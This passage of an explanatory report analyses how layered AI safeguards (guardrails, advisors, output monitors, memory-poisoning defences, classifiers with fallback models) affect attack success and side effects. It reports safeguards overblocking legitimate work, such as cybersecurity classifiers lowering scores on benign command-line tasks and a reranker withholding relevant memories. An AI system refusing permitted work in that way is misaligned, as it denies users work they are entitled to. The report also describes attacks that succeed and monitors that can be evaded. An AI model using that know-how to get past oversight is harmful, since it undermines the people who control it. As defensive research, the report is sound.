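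There is better evidence that the guardrails helped GPT more than Claude in this setting. The two effects differ by 26.5 points, with a margin of error of about 18. But this is the largest difference among four settings, so it probably overstates the real one. Averaged over all four, the guardrails lowered GPT's rate by 6.9 points and raised Claude's by 2.1, a difference of 9 points with a margin of error of about 10. Lee and colleagues warn that their largest effects come from one configuration and one random seed, and should count as "motivating rather than definitive" until someone repeats the experiment.

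The researchers tentatively suggest that the guardrails check structured output, such as action requests and citations of procedures, while Claude may have expressed more of its harmful decisions in ordinary prose, which they do not check. This could explain why the guardrails did little for Claude, but not why they would make attacks more successful. The evidence about the advisor is more direct. In the researchers' logs, an advisor running on Claude approved many requests that an advisor running on GPT vetoed, so changing the model that operates the plant also changed one of the safeguards.

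The attacks differed too, because the attacking system generated new ones for each model. To compare the models fairly, Lee and colleagues replayed the same 149 recorded sessions against both. Over the original eight configurations, attacks had succeeded 23.7% of the time against GPT and 37.5% against Claude. In the replay, the rates were 11.4% and 8.7%, so Claude's apparent disadvantage disappeared. However, the replay does not fully correct the comparison, because the researchers had filtered the sessions and none came from the configuration with the 16.7-point fall.

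### Effects of removing one safeguard at a time

The results for GPT in normal operation also show how much the one-at-a-time shortcuts can mislead. Attack success was 26.4% with no safeguards and 1.4% with guardrails and advisor together, a fall of 25 points. Each shortcut divides this fall differently:

| Method | Guardrails | Advisor | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add each to the unprotected system | 5.6 | 8.3 | 13.9 |
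| Remove each from the full stack | 16.7 | 19.4 | 36.1 |
| Average of the two | 11.1 | 13.9 | 25.0 |

The benefits measured by adding one safeguard at a time sum to little more than half of the combined benefit, and those measured by removing one at a time sum to more than all of it. Averaging the two measurements for each safeguard gives contributions that add up to the actual fall. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value and use it to divide a joint gain among the members of a team. For larger stacks, the Shapley value is the average of a safeguard's contribution over every order in which a developer could add the safeguards, which again requires testing all 2^k configurations.

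The safeguards appear to reinforce each other here, but the interaction effect is −11.1 points with a margin of error of about 17 points, so this may be chance. One possible reason for the reinforcement is that the ten guardrails include a channel for the advisor's vetoes, which is useless without an advisor.

A single switch controlled all ten guardrails, so the experiment cannot show which of them helped. Testing every combination would take up to 1,024 configurations. At 72 sessions each, that is almost 74,000 sessions for one model, with the plant state and the advisor held fixed.

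### Adding safeguards to a more robust model

The benefit of a safeguard also depends on how well the model behaves without it. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-5-Mini to give priority to the more trusted source when instructions conflict, such as when a system prompt tells the model to keep a password secret and a user asks for it. The model gave priority to the more trusted source in 84.1% of conflicts before training and 94.1% after, on average over 16 tests.

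The researchers then added five safeguards to the original model and to the trained one:

- an addition to the system prompt that explains which instructions take priority
- a repetition of the trusted instruction after the untrusted one
- an output monitor, which judges whether the answer follows the right instruction
- an output rewriter, which revises the answer to follow it better
- best-of-four selection, with a model choosing the answer that follows it best

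Most of these safeguards made the original model more robust, and the rewriter and the repeated instruction did so with only a slight loss of capability. In the trained model, small gains in robustness came with larger losses of capability, and some safeguards lowered both. The researchers published these results as a chart without exact figures. They added each safeguard separately, so the experiment measures how each one combines with training, but not how the five combine with one another.

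A rewriter with fixed repair and error rates can produce this reversal. Suppose it repairs half of the answers that follow the wrong instruction but spoils 4% of those that follow the right one. At a robustness of 84.1%, it repairs 8.0% of all answers and spoils 3.4%, a gain of 4.6 points. At 94.1%, it repairs 3.0% and spoils 3.8%, a loss of 0.8 points. The more robust model gives fewer wrong answers to repair and more right ones to spoil, so in this example the rewriter stops being useful once robustness reaches about 93%.

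In the comparison, training also changed the monitor, the rewriter and the best-of-four judge, because each ran on the same model as the assistant. A model that checks its own work may miss the errors it tends to make.

Tests with people who adapted their attacks gave a more favourable picture of the monitor. Guo and colleagues recruited 127 red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) and paid bonuses for success:

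| System | Tasks | Average attempts per task | Tasks on which the attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 271 | 32.8 | 36.2% |
| Trained model | 265 | 52.4 | 11.7% |
| Trained model with monitor | 268 | 43.1 | 7.1% |

The monitor reduced the success rate by 4.6 points, but the margin of error is about 5 points, and the red-teamers made fewer attempts per task against the system with the monitor. They succeeded on 0.2% of attempts with the monitor and 0.4% without it. In a separate test, Guo and colleagues trained a language model to attack the system, and its success rate grew more slowly when the monitor was on. They conclude that a monitor can be worthwhile against some adaptive attackers even if it does little against a fixed set of attacks.

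The scoring in the test with people favoured the monitor. Any answer it flagged counted as a failed attack, so on a given answer the monitor could only help the defence. The test did not measure how many good answers the monitor flags, which a provider would also need to know.

### The cost of four stacked memory defences

Some AI agents store facts from earlier conversations and look them up later. An attacker can exploit this by planting a false or malicious memory. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) measured the side effects of four defences against such attacks when nobody is attacking.

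Sanitisation blocks messages that contain suspicious phrases. Provenance checking blocks messages that don't come from the user. Anomaly detection uses a language model to check whether each message looks suspicious before the agent stores anything from it. A reranker acts later, when the agent looks up memories to answer a question. It uses the model to check whether each memory is trustworthy and withholds those that fail the check.

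Bhowmik tested each defence alone, all four together, and none, which is 6 of the 16 possible configurations. Each run used 750 messages from five conversations and 255 questions about them, and Bhowmik ran every configuration three times:

| Defence | Change in accuracy (points) | Extra tokens | Messages blocked | Retrieved memories withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanitisation | +0.7 | 0% | 0% | – |
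| Provenance | +0.8 | 0% | 0% | – |
| Anomaly detection | +4.7 | 1.5% | 0.4% | – |
| Reranker | +0.6 | 3.0% | – | 2.2% |
| All four | +4.7 | 4.5% | 0.4% | 1.3% |

Sanitisation and provenance checking never blocked anything, so they could not affect the answers. The remaining configurations therefore cover every on-off combination of anomaly detection and the reranker. Together, these two add exactly as many tokens as the sum of what each adds alone. Summing their separate effects on accuracy predicts a gain of 5.3 points, close to the 4.7 measured for the full stack, though the 95% interval for that measurement runs from 0.1 to 9.4.

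Bhowmik doesn't count the higher accuracy as a benefit. Blocking a message changes which memories the agent extracts from later messages, and such changes can raise or lower the score by chance. Accuracy on one conversation rose by 9 points under provenance checking, although the defence did nothing. The three runs for each configuration help show this noise, but five conversations are too few to detect a drop of one or two points.

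The reranker withheld at least one memory for 14.9% of the questions. In a sample of 50 withheld memories, the content justified withholding only 2, and 26 were relevant to the question. Withholding these turned a correct answer into a wrong one in only 3 cases, so the accuracy scores also showed little of this side effect. The stack withheld fewer memories than the reranker alone, but this isn't good evidence of an interaction, because the two configurations had different memories to judge.

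Stacking caused one complete failure during development. Each defence wrapped the next, but the reranker was written to read the stored memories directly. It could not reach them inside the stack, so it crashed on every question. Bhowmik fixed this before the reported runs. Testing the reranker alone would not have revealed the bug, and no error rate or divergence bound could have predicted it.

A failure that went unnoticed would have been worse. An earlier version of Bhowmik's code treated a memory as trustworthy if the call to the judging model failed. A reranker that failed this way would withhold nothing, so it would appear to have no side effects while providing no protection. The corrected code stops the run when a call fails, and Bhowmik also checks that each defence has returned a verdict on every item. A provider could run the same check in a live system by counting each safeguard's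 verdicts.

The earlier version also shows how hard it is to keep everything else fixed. It reported that the reranker reduced accuracy by 4.4 points, but the answers with and without the reranker came from different models. Switching models accounted for 2.9 of those points. With the same model, the difference was 1.5 points, which was within the margin of error.

### Effects on other risks

A stack test can miss harm if it measures only the risk that a safeguard targets. In *One Risk Down, Another Up*, Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025) tested 32 models whose weights had been changed, either by their developers or by the researchers, to reduce a safety, fairness or privacy risk. They then measured the other two kinds of risk. Across 166 measurements, risk rose significantly in 83, fell significantly in 45, and did not change significantly in 38.

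These defences are built into the model, and the study excludes external filters, so its rates give little evidence of how often a classifier or system prompt would have side effects. But developers usually place inference-time layers around a model that has already had safety training, so the stack also has to handle the side effects of that training.

A side effect could be harmful in one model and beneficial in another. One method of safety training raised a measure of privacy risk by 28% in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, but lowered it by 9% in a larger Llama model and by 3% in a Gemma model. The result could also depend on the test. After a different safety defence, the small Llama model complied with 31% fewer direct requests for private information, which on its own would suggest that privacy had improved. But attempts to extract real email addresses from the model's training data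 succeeded 13% more often.

The percentages are relative changes, and the statistical tests compare five repeated runs on the same prompts. The tests show that a particular defended model differs from its original version on those prompts, not that the method would have the same effect if someone retrained the model. In four cases, Meng and colleagues also trained the original model on school mathematics for the same number of steps. In two of them, this raised the risk by less than the defence had, and in the other two it lowered the risk, so ordinary training does not fully explain the side effects.

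Measuring nine kinds of risk, as Meng and colleagues did, would produce 288 results instead of 32 for a stack of five safeguards. This requires more test requests but no more configurations, and some of the 288 results will look significant by chance.

### Fable and Mythos

Outsiders can seldom switch off a commercial product's safeguards, but comparing two versions of the same model that Anthropic sells comes close to testing it with safeguards on and off. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable as the version for general use, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. Mowshowitz writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that the only difference is that Mythos has more permissive safeguards. If both versions are given the same test under the same conditions, the difference between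 their scores is the effect of Fable's additional safeguards.

*The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that Anthropic published such a pair of scores for the previous release, version 5.1. On Terminal-Bench, which tests how well a model completes tasks on a computer's command line, Fable scored 5.1 percentage points below Mythos. Anthropic attributed the gap to the cybersecurity safeguards, although the tasks did not involve cyberattacks. The gap therefore measures how much false alarms reduce the model's performance for users, which a test of attack success would miss.

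We can't tell from the gap alone how often the safeguards interfered. When they trigger, a weaker model takes over. If this happened on 10% of the tasks, the weaker model's success rate on those tasks would have to be 51 points lower than the stronger model's to produce the gap. If it happened on 20%, about 26 points lower would be enough. A provider would respond differently to these two cases, either by making the classifier more accurate or by offering a better fallback model.

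A safety result for one version may not hold for the other. For the original release, Anthropic assessed the alignment of Mythos 5 and inferred that Fable 5 would be similar because the underlying model was the same. This inference is reasonable as long as the safeguards don't trigger. When they do, another model answers the user, and that model's alignment matters instead.

The fallback model can also be the weak point. According to paddo, every successful attack in Anthropic's tests of version 5.1 ran on the fallback model. An evaluation of Mythos alone could not have found these failures. Mythos might have complied with the same requests, so the failures don't prove that the fallback made Fable less safe than Mythos. Running the same attacks on both Fable and Mythos would show whether it did.

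Identical tests of Fable and Mythos would still cover only two of the many possible configurations. Mythos has safeguards of its own, so it can't serve as an unprotected baseline. Fable adds several more at once, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the biology classifier, the cybersecurity classifier and the fallback model. Rates from real use are even harder to compare, because vetted organisations and the general public send different requests.

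Comparing successive versions of Fable doesn't isolate the effect of the safeguards either. Between versions 5 and 5.1, Anthropic changed the model and also relaxed the cybersecurity rules to allow some searches for software vulnerabilities. To separate the effects of the two changes, the company would also have to test the new model with the old rules.
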